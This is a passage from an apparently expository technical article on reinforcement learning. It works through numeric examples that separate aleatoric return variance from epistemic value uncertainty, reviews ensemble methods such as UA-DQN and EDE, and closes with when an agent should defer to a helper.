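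At the second state, the averaged model gives even odds of 100 or 0, so *T* is 2,500. The average return variance is 10,000 × (0.5 − 0.2727) = 2,272.7, and the value uncertainty is the difference, 227.3. At the start, the next state's mean value is 50 or 0 with equal chance, which has variance 625. The average chance variation in the next state's value is (0.5 − 0.2727) × 2,727.3 = 619.8. Each recursion adds half of what it found at the second state:

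| Quantity | Source term at the start | Half the figure at the second state | Result at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total predictive variance | 625.0 | 1,250.0 | 1,875.0 |
| Average return variance | 619.8 | 1,136.4 | 1,756.2 |
| Value uncertainty | 5.2 | 113.6 | 118.8 |

A direct calculation agrees. The value is 100*pq*, and its variance is 10,000 × (0.2727² − 0.25²) = 118.8.

With 49 successes and 49 failures at each step, both beliefs become Beta(50,50). The total predictive variance doesn't change, because the agent still predicts a win with probability ¼, but its composition does:

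| Tries at each step | Total predictive variance | Average return variance | Value uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,875 | 1,388.9 | 486.1 |
| 8 | 1,875 | 1,756.2 | 118.8 |
| 98 | 1,875 | 1,862.6 | 12.4 |

An agent that solved Sobel's equation in its averaged model would get 1,875 in all three rows. As a measure of the agent's ignorance, this is 16 times the correct value after eight tries and 151 times the correct value after 98. It may equal the actual return variance, as it does if *p* and *q* are both exactly ½, but the agent can't tell from the number whether it does.

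*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests its own decomposition against the common intuition that all the variance should be epistemic with no data and aleatoric with infinite data. The Bayesian decomposition satisfies the second condition but not, in general, the first. Before its first try (the top row), this agent already attributes 74% of the variance to chance, because winning depends partly on luck in nearly every environment it considers possible.

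### Why the earlier bounds are too high

With *Q*<sub>max</sub> = 100, O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound is 1,364 at the start after eight tries. Luis and colleagues compare their result with a tighter bound, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2020, which replaces *Q*<sub>max</sub> with the mean value of each next state. In the example, the tighter bound's source term at the start is 0.0227 × 50² = 56.8, and the bound is 56.8 + 113.6 = 170.5, still 43% too high.

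The excess comes from averaging. The agent reaches the second state half the time, so an error of 10 in the value there becomes an error of 5 in the value at the start. The error's variance should therefore shrink to a quarter, but the recursion multiplies it by *P̄*, which is a half. The exact source term is smaller to compensate, at 5.2 instead of 56.8. Luis and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the other source term. The two are equal when the transitions and the policy are both deterministic, since each error then passes back from a single next state.

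The correction can make the source term negative. In an earlier example, an action leads to A or B with known probability ½ each, and the values of A and B are independent with variance 100. The action's value has variance 50, but the upper-bound recursion gave 100. If A and B have the same mean value, the first variance in the exact source term is 0. The second is the average of (*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)² / 4, which is 200 / 4 = 50. The source term is therefore 0 − 50 = −50, and the recursion gives the correct variance, −50 + ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 50.

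A negative source term is awkward as a measure of what the agent doesn't know about a state, and Luis and colleagues call theirs a *relative* local uncertainty. When the theorem's assumptions fail, negative source terms can also make the computed value uncertainty negative. The assumptions can fail even if the real environment never returns to a state, because a standard Dirichlet posterior gives every state some chance of following every other, so the sampled environments contain loops. Luis and colleagues therefore replace negative source terms with zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, the result lies between the exact answer and the bound of Zhou and colleagues. In the example with A and B, this change brings back the overestimate of 100.

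### One unknown met many times

Sobel's recursion works whether or not the agent returns to the same states, but the exact recursion for value uncertainty does not. To see why, take a single state that pays a reward at every step forever. In the first version, the agent knows the mean reward, and each reward carries fresh, independent noise of variance *v*. The return variance is *v* / (1 − γ²). In the second version, the reward is a constant μ that the agent doesn't know, and its belief about μ has variance *v*. The value is μ / (1 − γ), so the value uncertainty is

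$$U = \frac{v}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At γ = 0.9 the first formula gives 5.26*v* and the second gives 100*v*.

The Bellman equation for the second version is *V* = μ + γ*V*, and taking the variance of both sides gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = v + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mu, V) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

With γ = 0.9 the covariance is 10*v*, and the three terms are *v*, 18*v* and 81*v*, which add up to 100*v*. A recursion that treats μ as a new, independent unknown at each visit drops the middle term and settles at 5.26*v*. In Sobel's derivation the corresponding term is zero, because good luck now doesn't make good luck later more likely. Here it is positive, because an agent that overestimates μ now also overestimates it at every later step.

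Assuming independence understates the variance by a factor of (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the correct standard deviation is 4.4 times the one the agent computes. In the example with A and B, the error instead overstates the variance. A recursion of this kind can therefore be too high or too low in an environment where paths both branch and loop.

Unknown transitions cause the same problem. Suppose the two steps in the earlier example are the same gamble, so that the agent needs two successes in a row with a single unknown probability *q*. Under Beta(5,5), the average of *q*² is 0.273, so the agent should predict a win with probability 0.273, but the averaged model gives 0.25. The value 100*q*² has variance 235, while the recursion still gives 118.8. The law of total variance still holds, but the first step of the derivation fails because the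 average of a product no longer equals the product of the averages.

Luis and colleagues regard the ban on revisiting states as harmless because the states of any task with a fixed number of steps can include the time, so "the room at step 3" and "the room at step 7" are different states. This removes the loops, but if the room behaves the same way at both steps, the two states share one set of unknown probabilities, which violates the assumption that the unknowns are independent.

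Whether this matters depends on how the agent counts its data. Suppose each run has ten steps in the same room, with one unknown mean reward, noise of variance 1 and no discount, and the agent has completed 100 runs. If it pools all 1,000 rewards, its estimate of the mean reward has variance 0.001. The value is ten times the mean reward, so the variance of the value estimate is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If it keeps a separate count for each step, it has 100 rewards per step, so each step's estimate has variance 0.01 and the ten variances again add up to 0.1. But if it pools the counts and then adds up the steps as if their estimates were independent, it gets 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, which is too small.

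### Tests of the exact recursion

Luis and colleagues tested the recursion as an exploration bonus. The agent drew five environments from its posterior, found the values in each, used them to estimate the source term, and solved the recursion. On Deep Sea, the diver task from the previous section, it lost less reward over 1,000 episodes than any comparison method, including one that used Zhou and colleagues' bound. This favours the exact source term for exploration, but it doesn't test the variance itself, because every method counted each observed transition several times to speed up learning. That makes the posterior narrower than the data justify.

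The second test was a grid of seven connected rooms, where the agent can walk in circles and 5% of its moves go astray. The agent using the recursion again lost the least reward, much less than one using the plain variance of the five sampled values. Luis and colleagues attribute that gap to the plain variance's larger estimates, which take more episodes to shrink. Those larger estimates may be more accurate. The plain variance is noisy with five samples, but it requires no assumption about revisits, while the recursion omits the covariance between visits. An agent that underestimates its uncertainty stops exploring sooner, which can reduce the reward it loses in a small task.

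For neural networks, Luis and colleagues dropped the subtracted part of the exact source term, which leaves the source term of Zhou and colleagues' bound. Estimates of this term averaged only about 0.001 in many environments, which made it difficult to train a network on them. Luis and colleagues therefore used the variance of the value estimates across an ensemble as the source term. But this variance already includes uncertainty from later states, so the recursion counts that uncertainty again at every step. If the ensemble's variance is the same *w* in every state, the output is γ²*w* / (1 − γ²), or 4.3*w* at γ = 0.9 and 49*w* at γ = 0.99.

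The inflated estimate has no clear meaning as a variance in units of squared reward, but it still worked well as a penalty. On 12 standard offline reinforcement learning datasets, subtracting its square root from the value gave an average score of 70.4, compared with 55.8 for subtracting the ensemble's own standard deviation. When the agent also took the lower of two value estimates as a second source of caution, the scores were 70.2 and 72.7 respectively. The weight on the uncertainty was the same throughout, so the inflated estimate may have scored higher in the first comparison partly because the agents needed a larger penalty.

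### How return variance sets the need for data

Return variance does not measure ignorance, but it does determine how quickly an agent can reduce ignorance by watching complete runs. The mean of *n* independent returns has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(s)}{n}$$

If *p* and *q* are both ½ in the two-step example, the return variance is 1,875, and an agent needs to average 1,875 / 25 = 75 runs to get a standard error of 5. With a return variance of 100, it would need four runs.

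An agent that learns a model instead of averaging returns gets nearly the same figure. Suppose it completes 100 runs, reaches the second state in 50 of them and wins 25 times. With uniform priors, its value uncertainty at the start state is then 18.0, while the variance of the average return is 1,875 / 100 = 18.75.

The two figures agree because of the law of total variance. Take a state that the agent reaches with probability *d*, where the source term of the return variance is *c*. In *N* runs the agent sees this state about *Nd* times, so its epistemic variance there is roughly *c* / (*Nd*). An error at this state affects the start value in proportion to *d*, which multiplies the variance by *d*², so the state contributes *dc* / *N*. Summing *dc* over all states gives the return variance σ², as shown earlier by repeated substitution in Sobel's recursion, so the total is σ² / *N*. In the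 example, the start contributes 625 / 100 = 6.25 and the second state contributes ½ × 2,500 / 100 = 12.5, for a total of 18.75.

This depends on the agent's data coming from its own runs under the policy it is evaluating. Suppose instead that it learns from someone else's record, with 100 tries of the first step and only two of the second, one of them a win. The value uncertainty is then 132, about seven times as high, although the return variance is the same. Return variance determines how much data the agent needs to reach a given level of certainty, but the agent has to check the counts to know how much data it has.

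The same law appears in the analysis of regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Suppose each episode has *H* steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An exploration bonus has to cover the likely error in the average next value after *n* visits. A cautious designer who knows only that values lie between 0 and *H* would use a bonus of about *H* / √*n*. *UCB Momentum Q-learning* instead estimates the variance of the next value and uses a bonus whose main term is proportional to

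$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{estimated variance of the next value}}{n}}$$

The numerator estimates the source term for return variance, and dividing it by the count gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The proof then adds up these variances over an episode. By the law of total variance, the expected sum equals the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most of order *H*² because the total lies between 0 and *H*. Bounding the variance at each of the *H* steps separately, at order *H*², would give a looser bound of order *H*³, because it ignores that on average only a few steps per episode can have variance that large.

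With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, the smaller sum lowers the main term of the regret bound from √(*H*⁴*SAT*) to √(*H*³*SAT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a tenfold reduction for episodes of 100 steps, and the new rate matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee over a long run. The bound is informative about how regret grows but not about its actual size, because the constant in front of the main term is 126*e*¹²⁷, or about 10⁵⁷, which the paper does not try to reduce. The paper's simulation gives every algorithm the same simplified bonus, based only on counts and the number of steps left, so only the proof supports the benefit of estimating the variance.

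## Methods that estimate both variances

An agent that needs both variances usually gets them from an ensemble whose members each output a whole return distribution, for example as a list of quantiles. The spread within each member reflects chance, and the disagreement between members reflects ignorance. After many flips of the fair coin, every member should output the quantiles (0, 100). For the untried machine, half the members might output (0, 0) and the rest (100, 100). Pooling all the quantiles gives 0 or 100 at even odds in both cases, but the variance is within members for the coin and between members for the machine.

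If we treat each ensemble member as an equally likely environment, the law of total variance applies. The average of the members' variances is the average return variance, and the variance of their means is the value uncertainty. Published methods differ from this in which quantities they compute and how they train the members.

### A Gaussian return with dropout

The Double Uncertain Value Network, which Moerland and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses one network instead of an ensemble. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian return distribution. Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units, so the network acts as a different ensemble member for each set. To choose an action, the agent samples a set of units to switch off, samples a return for each action from the resulting Gaussians, and takes the action with the highest sampled return.

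Moerland and colleagues point out that dropout alone misses uncertainty about later states. After many visits to a state, the network becomes sure of its value, even if it knows little about the next state. They therefore train the standard deviation by passing it back from the next state:

$$\text{target for } \sigma(s,a) = \gamma\,\sigma(s',a')$$

This rule has no source term. In the earlier example of a door that leads to two buttons, the return has standard deviation 50 because the agent presses one at random. Each button's reward is fixed, so both buttons have standard deviation 0, and the rule passes 0 back to the door. Sobel's recursion would add 2,500, the variance between the buttons' values. In a deterministic environment, a fully trained network of this kind has a standard deviation of 0 everywhere, even if the policy is random. Until training is complete, its output reflects how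 much of the initial width remains.

Moerland and colleagues also tried drawing sample returns at the next state and fitting the Gaussian to them, with comparable results. This captures the spread between the buttons but mixes it with the network's epistemic uncertainty about the next state. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticizes the Double Uncertain Value Network for giving only one aggregate uncertainty.

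The network was built for exploration, where an aggregate can be enough. On the chain tasks described earlier, combining dropout with the return distribution worked better than using either alone, although all three versions struggled with 100 states. On standard control tasks, all three versions did about as well as random exploration. Each result averages only five runs, and Moerland and colleagues found dropout unstable and tedious to tune.

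### Separate figures from two networks

UA-DQN, short for uncertainty-aware DQN, is the algorithm that *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces to keep the two uncertainties apart. Write *y*<sub>i</sub>(θ) for quantile *i* of the return under network weights θ. The weights have a posterior, and the two figures are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big] \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)$$

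The epistemic estimate is the variance of each quantile across networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric estimate is the variance of the quantiles after each is averaged across networks. The two add up to the variance of all the networks' quantiles pooled.

Training many networks is expensive, so UA-DQN uses only two, A and B:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i(\theta_A) - y_i(\theta_B))^2\big] \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i(\theta_A),\, y_i(\theta_B)\big)$$

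The covariance works because both networks' predictions reflect the true spread of the return, but their errors are independent. Both estimators are unbiased if A and B are independent draws from the posterior. UA-DQN approximates such draws by pulling each network's weights toward its own random starting point during training.

A third network estimates the mean return of each action. The agent subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from this mean, which penalizes actions with more random returns. It then adds normal noise with variance β times the epistemic variance, which makes it explore actions it knows little about. It takes the action with the highest result.

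### The cliff experiment

The paper tests these choices on a grid of two rows and five columns, with a cliff along one side. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. At each windy tile, the wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off the ledge, and a fall restarts the environment. The path along the ledge has an expected return of 4.8, and the longer safe path always returns 4.

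Four agents learned the task with 30 random seeds each. A standard quantile agent, QR-DQN, fell most often, because it preferred the ledge and also took random steps. UA-DQN with λ = 0 fell less often, and its falls came only from using the ledge. Two versions with λ = 0.5 learned to take the safe path, one using the two-network covariance and the other using the variance of a single network's quantiles. The single-network version took longer to find the safe path and fell more often while learning.

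The paper attributes the extra falls to overestimated aleatoric uncertainty. With λ = 0.5, the agent should switch to the safe path once its estimated standard deviation is more than 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 higher for the ledge than for the safe path. Early in training, a network's quantiles for the safe path scatter around 4 because the network is inaccurate. The naive variance includes this scatter as if it were randomness in the return, whereas in the covariance the two networks' separate errors cancel on average. If the agent has tried the safe path less often than the ledge, the naive estimate inflates the safe path's risk more than the ledge's, and the agent keeps walking along the ledge.

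The experiment shows that mistaking epistemic uncertainty for return variance can make a cautious agent less safe while it learns. It provides less evidence about accuracy, because the task requires only ranking two paths correctly, which both versions eventually did.

### Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty

UA-DQN's epistemic estimate doesn't measure uncertainty about the value. Suppose an ensemble has two equally likely members, one with quantiles (0, 100) and the other with (40, 60). Both have mean 50, so the agent is certain of the value. The variances within the members are 2,500 and 100, which average 1,300.

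UA-DQN's formulas compare the members quantile by quantile. The lower quantile is 0 or 40, with variance 400, and the upper quantile is 100 or 60, also with variance 400. Averaging each quantile across members gives 20 and 80, which have variance 900.

| Definition | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of means, average variance within members | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| UA-DQN | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |

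The 400 is uncertainty about the shape of the return distribution. More data would settle whether the payouts are 0 and 100 or 40 and 60, so this uncertainty is reducible, but it has no effect on the mean. If *m* is the mean of a member's quantiles, then in general

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(m)}_{\text{value uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i - m)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about shape}}$$

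UA-DQN's epistemic estimate is therefore never smaller than the value uncertainty. The two are equal when the members' distributions differ only by a shift, as (0, 20) and (80, 100) do.

The example also clarifies the claim that a single network's quantile variance is biased. A randomly chosen member has variance 2,500 or 100, so the estimate averages 1,300. This overestimates UA-DQN's 900 but is an unbiased estimate of the average return variance.

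The bent coin shows how far the definitions can diverge. Before any flips, every chance of heads is equally likely, so the quantile at level τ is 100 with probability τ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 10,000τ(1 − τ), which averages 1,667 over all levels, and its mean is 100τ, which has variance 833 across levels. The law of total variance gave the same two numbers in the first section, but with 833 for value uncertainty and 1,667 for average return variance. The gap in the epistemic figures then widens, in relative terms, as the agent learns. If half the flips come up heads, exact posteriors with very many quantiles give:

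| Flips seen | Value uncertainty | UA-DQN epistemic | Average return variance | UA-DQN aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 833 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 833 |
| 100 | 24 | 278 | 2,476 | 2,222 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 28 | 2,500 | 2,472 |

Increasing the number of flips from 100 to 10,000 divides the value uncertainty by about 100 but UA-DQN's figure by only about 10. A slight change in the chance of heads moves the quantiles near the middle from 0 to 100, so these quantiles stay uncertain long after the agent knows the mean accurately.

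The shape term is useful to an agent that cares about bad outcomes, because such an agent needs to know whether the worst payout is 0 or 40. An agent that only wants the highest mean gains nothing by exploring to reduce the shape term. Ensemble Quantile Networks, a later method, would give 900 and 0 for the two-member example and omit the 400.

### Caution, exploration and replay

An agent can also act on both kinds of uncertainty without measuring either as a variance. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 25%. It computes the CVaR of each ensemble member's return distribution to account for chance, then the CVaR of those values across members to account for ignorance. With four equally weighted members and a 25% share, the result is the lowest of the four members' values.

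In the two-member example with a 50% share, the members' CVaRs are 0 and 40, so this composite score is 0. Averaging across members gives 20, as does taking the worst half of all four pooled quantiles. The composite is therefore more pessimistic here than the agent's overall forecast. But in Eriksson and colleagues' simulation with mixtures of 100 normal distributions, averaging understated the total risk and the composite came closer to it.

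They tested the method on a simulated five-lane motorway with ten other vehicles. Each agent had 20 runs of 100,000 steps, and the table gives mean crashes with standard errors:

| Agent | Crashes | Average return in the worst 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One categorical network | 840 ± 150 | 19.5 |
| UA-DQN | 1,061 ± 14 | 16.9 |
| Ensemble of four, no caution | 617 ± 100 | 20.9 |
| Ensemble of four, cautious about chance | 646 ± 128 | 21.5 |
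| Ensemble of four, cautious about both | 341 ± 44 | 24.2 |

Making the ensemble cautious about chance alone made no clear difference, but adding caution about disagreement between its members nearly halved its crashes. This is good evidence that such disagreement is useful for avoiding accidents. The comparison with UA-DQN is less informative because the two methods also differ in their networks and in how they measure risk.

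The ensemble also gives less weight to members that differ from its average. This can limit the influence of a badly trained member, but it also reduces the disagreement that the agent needs to estimate its epistemic uncertainty.

For exploration, the agent needs only the epistemic variance. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) multiply the square root of this variance by a constant and add the result to the estimated value of each action. Their method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), is for games that generate new levels, where exploring the training levels can teach the agent things it will need in unseen ones. States that look alike can have different values in different levels, and Jiang and colleagues count this variation as aleatoric because the agent can't tell which level it is in.

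EDE uses UA-DQN's formulas with more ensemble members. Jiang and colleagues mistakenly write the total uncertainty as the variance of the mean return. In the two-member example, that variance is 0, but the components that should add up to it sum to 1,300. The mistake doesn't affect the exploration bonus, which doesn't use the total.

On Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, EDE's median test score over five runs was almost three times QR-DQN's. On Crafter, a survival game, replacing only the exploration method of an existing agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. An ablation is the most relevant result for separating the variances. Exploring with the total uncertainty did significantly worse on the test levels than exploring with the epistemic part alone, so removing the aleatoric part helped. The ablation doesn't show whether also removing uncertainty about the shape of the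 return distribution would help more.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use both figures to choose which past steps an agent should replay. They add the squared distance between the mean estimate and the training target to the ensemble's disagreement, because members that start out identical would agree even if they were all wrong. The priority of a step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{disagreement} + \text{squared distance to target}}{\text{aleatoric figure}}\right)$$

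This comes from a Bayesian calculation of how much one noisy observation reduces uncertainty about a mean, so noisier steps get lower priority.

The extra distance term adds some of the return's randomness to the epistemic estimate. Suppose every member has learned the fair coin perfectly, with quantiles (0, 100). The disagreement is 0, but each target is 0 or 100 while the mean is 50, so the squared distance is always 2,500. The epistemic estimate is therefore 2,500, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin. Dividing by the aleatoric variance, also 2,500, gives 1, so the priority is ½ log 2 = 0.35 regardless of the coin's payoffs. Noisier coins therefore don't get more replay, but the priority also never falls to 0. The numerator alone would give noisier coins more replay, which is consistent with Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' report that it didn't work well as the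 priority.

In a test with five slot-machine arms that had the same mean and standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1, replay based on TD errors oversampled the noisy arms. The new priority did about as well as prioritizing by the true distance between each estimate and the mean, which an agent normally can't observe. On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten output heads had a higher median score with the new priority than with TD errors. The two versions differed only in the priority, so the comparison isolates its effect, although it used just three seeds per game. The ensemble took about 12% longer per iteration than a single quantile network on a graphics processor, and about 60% longer on an ordinary processor.

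### How the training target changes the split

Members can disagree correctly about one state and still give the wrong split for the state before it. Suppose a familiar state, with no reward and no discount, always leads to the untried machine. One member has quantiles (0, 0) for the machine and the other has (100, 100). The value uncertainty is 2,500 at the machine and also at the state before it. What the members learn about the earlier state depends on their training target:

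| Target for the earlier state | What the members learn | Variance within members | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own quantiles | (0, 0) and (100, 100) | 0 | 2,500 |
| Quantiles averaged across members | (50, 50) for both | 0 | 0 |
| Samples pooled from both members | (0, 100) for both | 2,500 | 0 |

Only the members' own targets preserve the ignorance. Averaging makes it disappear, and pooling turns it into apparent chance.

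Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, average the quantiles. All members of their ensemble share one target, so their estimates come to agree for any state and action that the agent has tried often enough. Kanazawa and colleagues accurately describe the remaining disagreement as a sign of novelty, since it shows whether the agent has been in a state but not whether the agent has learned what follows.

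UA-DQN has a similar limitation. Its two auxiliary networks train on the target from the main quantile algorithm, so at the earlier state both learn whatever the value network predicts for the machine. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this measures "one-step" uncertainty about the target rather than the total return, but argues that it still identifies rarely visited actions. The estimate is thus closer to the local uncertainty in O'Donoghue and colleagues' recursion than to the recursion's solution.

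Seeking novelty helped Kanazawa and colleagues' agent most in deterministic tasks. They also tested their method in a simulated power grid, which they describe as highly stochastic. After 4,800 steps, it had an average return of −48, compared with −123 for the standard algorithm. By 15,000 steps, the standard algorithm had reached −27, while their method was at −46. A version with a return distribution but only one ensemble member also ended behind the standard algorithm, at −39, so the ensemble can't fully explain why their method fell behind. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that exploring by epistemic uncertainty may be less straightforward in a random environment.

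### Shared data, shared layers and small ensembles

Members also have to disagree by the right amount. Suppose an agent has seen a noisy reward *n* times, the noise has variance *v*, and each member keeps a table. The variance of the estimated mean is about *v* / *n*. Members that all average the same *n* rewards agree exactly, so their disagreement is 0. If each member instead keeps each reward with probability *p*, the variance between their averages is about

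$$\frac{v}{n} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use *p* = ½, which gives the correct *v* / *n*. Eriksson and colleagues use *p* = ⅓, which gives twice as much. Jiang and colleagues don't divide the data. The members of their ensemble start from different random weights and train on different small batches, and they cite earlier evidence that such ensembles usually estimate uncertainty better. If the values were stored in a table, members trained this way would eventually agree completely. In a neural network they can go on disagreeing where data are scarce, but how much they disagree then depends partly on the initial weights. Kanazawa and colleagues found that the variance of those weights is an important setting.

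Both Jiang and colleagues and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues save computation by giving each ensemble member its own output head on top of shared layers. If the shared layers leave out a difference between states, the members can't disagree about that difference. The learned features in O'Donoghue and colleagues' method have the same limitation.

Small ensembles give noisy estimates of epistemic variance. UA-DQN's two-network estimates become exact as the number of quantiles grows, but only if the errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated. If instead each network shifts all its quantiles by its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution with variance *v*, the epistemic estimate still averages *v* but falls below *v* / 10 about a quarter of the time, however many quantiles there are. An agent could easily mistake such a low estimate for a sign that it knows the value well.

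*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* checks for these correlations by comparing one network with 20 outputs to an ensemble of 20 networks. With 10 units per layer, the single network's outputs were strongly correlated and its uncertainty estimates were poor. With 100 units per layer, its uncertainty estimates were close to the ensemble's. The comparison used a small regression problem, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be for a harder task.

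More ensemble members should make the variance estimate less noisy, but they don't always improve performance. Kanazawa and colleagues had an agent search a cube for a small target. The average return over 24 seeds was −12.7 with two members, −8.8 with three and −15.1 with ten, and they had no explanation for the drop. In a robot-hopping task, three members did better than two. Returns like these are weak evidence of how many members an accurate variance estimate needs.

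### Unfamiliar inputs

In states unlike the training data, both estimates depend on how the networks extrapolate. On a small regression problem, UA-DQN's two networks produced an epistemic estimate that was low near the data and high far from it, and an aleatoric estimate that matched the noise in the data. But away from the data there is no observed noise to match, so the aleatoric estimate is a guess.

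The variance between ensemble members and the variance within them can grow together far from the data, where ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. Suppose that at distance *x* from the data, two members have means 50 + *x* and 50 − *x*, and both have standard deviation 10*x*. At distance 1, the variance between members is 1 and the variance within them is 100. At distance 10, the figures are 100 and 10,000. The hundredfold rise in disagreement correctly indicates that the state is unfamiliar, but the variance attributed to chance has risen by the same factor. An agent that looks only at each variance's share of the total would attribute 99% of its uncertainty to chance at both distances, although it has no data at either.

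## Why the wrong variance misleads an agent deciding whether to stop or ask

An agent that mistakes its ignorance for chance may carry on when it should stop. Deferral means handing a decision to a human, an expert or a predefined backup policy, or simply stopping. A common rule compares an estimated variance *u*(*s*, *a*) with a threshold κ:

$$\text{in state } s: \quad \begin{cases} \text{take the agent's own action } a & \text{if } u(s,a) \le \kappa \\ \text{defer} & \text{if } u(s,a) > \kappa \end{cases}$$

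Any variance fits into this rule. Suppose κ is 100, so the agent defers when the standard deviation is above 10. For the fair coin and the untried machine, the rule gives these decisions:

| Situation | Return variance | Value uncertainty | Total predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin the agent knows is fair | 2,500: defer | 0: act | 2,500: defer |
| Machine before the first pull | 0: act | 2,500: defer | 2,500: defer |
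| Machine after one pull | 0: act | 0: act | 0: act |

An agent that defers when return variance is high will defer on every flip of the coin, even though it already knows the coin's average payout. It will never defer on the untried machine, because that machine's payout is fixed. If the agent uses total predictive variance instead, it will defer on the machine, but it will also keep deferring on the coin no matter how many flips it has seen.

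### How the two signals move as data arrive

The agent usually has to estimate return variance from samples. If it flips the fair coin *n* times and sees a share *p̂* of heads, the simplest "plug-in" estimate is 10,000*p̂*(1 − *p̂*). The variance of *p̂* is 0.25/*n*, so the estimate averages

$$2{,}500\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is 0 after one flip, 1,250 after two and 2,250 after ten.

Value uncertainty moves the other way. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), which proposes a framework for language-model agents, uses the variance of a Beta belief as an agent's epistemic uncertainty and its motive for interacting with others. A Beta(α, β) belief about a probability has variance

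$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

For a balanced belief with total count *N* = α + β, the value uncertainty is 2,500 / (*N* + 1), which is below 100 once *N* exceeds 24. The same formula applied to the bent coin earlier, where *N* was the number of flips plus 2.

| Flips | Average plug-in return variance | Value uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 556 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 500 |
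| 10 | 2,250 | 192 |
| 100 | 2,475 | 24 |

The value uncertainty in every row but the first assumes equal numbers of heads and tails. That isn't possible with one flip, so the first row uses the actual posterior.

With the threshold at 100, an agent that uses plug-in return variance doesn't ask after one flip, when it knows almost nothing. It starts asking once it has seen both heads and tails. An agent that uses value uncertainty asks at the beginning and stops asking once it knows the coin well enough.

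The plug-in estimate rises because small samples understate variance. Multiplying it by *n* / (*n* − 1) corrects this, so that it averages 2,500 for any *n* of at least two. But an estimate that stays level on average is no better for deciding when to stop asking. The agent also cannot reverse the rule and ask when return variance is low, because it would then keep asking about a machine whose payout it has already seen.

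### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can play a gamble or take a safe 45. Both gambles pay 50 on average, so without help it plays. If a helper reveals the machine's payout, the agent gets 100 half the time and takes the safe 45 otherwise, for an average of 72.5. The answer is therefore worth 72.5 − 50 = 22.5. Confirming the known coin's bias wouldn't change the agent's choice, so that answer is worth nothing.

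| What the helper reveals | Safe option | Average without help | Average with help | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's payout | 45 | 50 | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| The known coin's bias | 45 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| How the coin will land | 45 | 50 | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| The machine's payout | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last row has the same value uncertainty as the first, but the agent has no better option even if the machine pays 0. So the answer can't improve the agent's decision.

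This generalizes to any choice between an option with unknown value *V* and one with known value *c*. If *V* has mean μ and standard deviation σ under the agent's beliefs, learning *V* is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,c)] - \max(\mu,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}|V-c| - |\mu-c|\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|V-\mu| \le \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

The equality holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. For the machine, σ is 50 and the limit is 25, just above the 22.5 in the first row. If each question reduces the return by 10, the agent shouldn't ask when σ is below 20. Value uncertainty is therefore necessary for advice about averages to help, but the last row shows that it isn't sufficient. Return variance gives no such limit, because an answer about the average is worth up to 22.5 for the machine, whose return variance is 0, and nothing for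 the coin, whose return variance is 2,500.

The third row of the table covers a different kind of help, which is information about a particular outcome. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses a fair coin as its example of uncertainty that no further context or training data can reduce. But a helper may be able to see how the coin will land. High return variance can therefore be a good reason to ask when the helper knows more than the agent about this particular outcome.

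The two kinds of help also differ over repeated decisions. If the agent will face the choice ten times, learning the machine's payout is still worth only 22.5 in total, because the agent could learn it with one pull. Seeing how the coin will land is worth 22.5 each time, or 225 in total.

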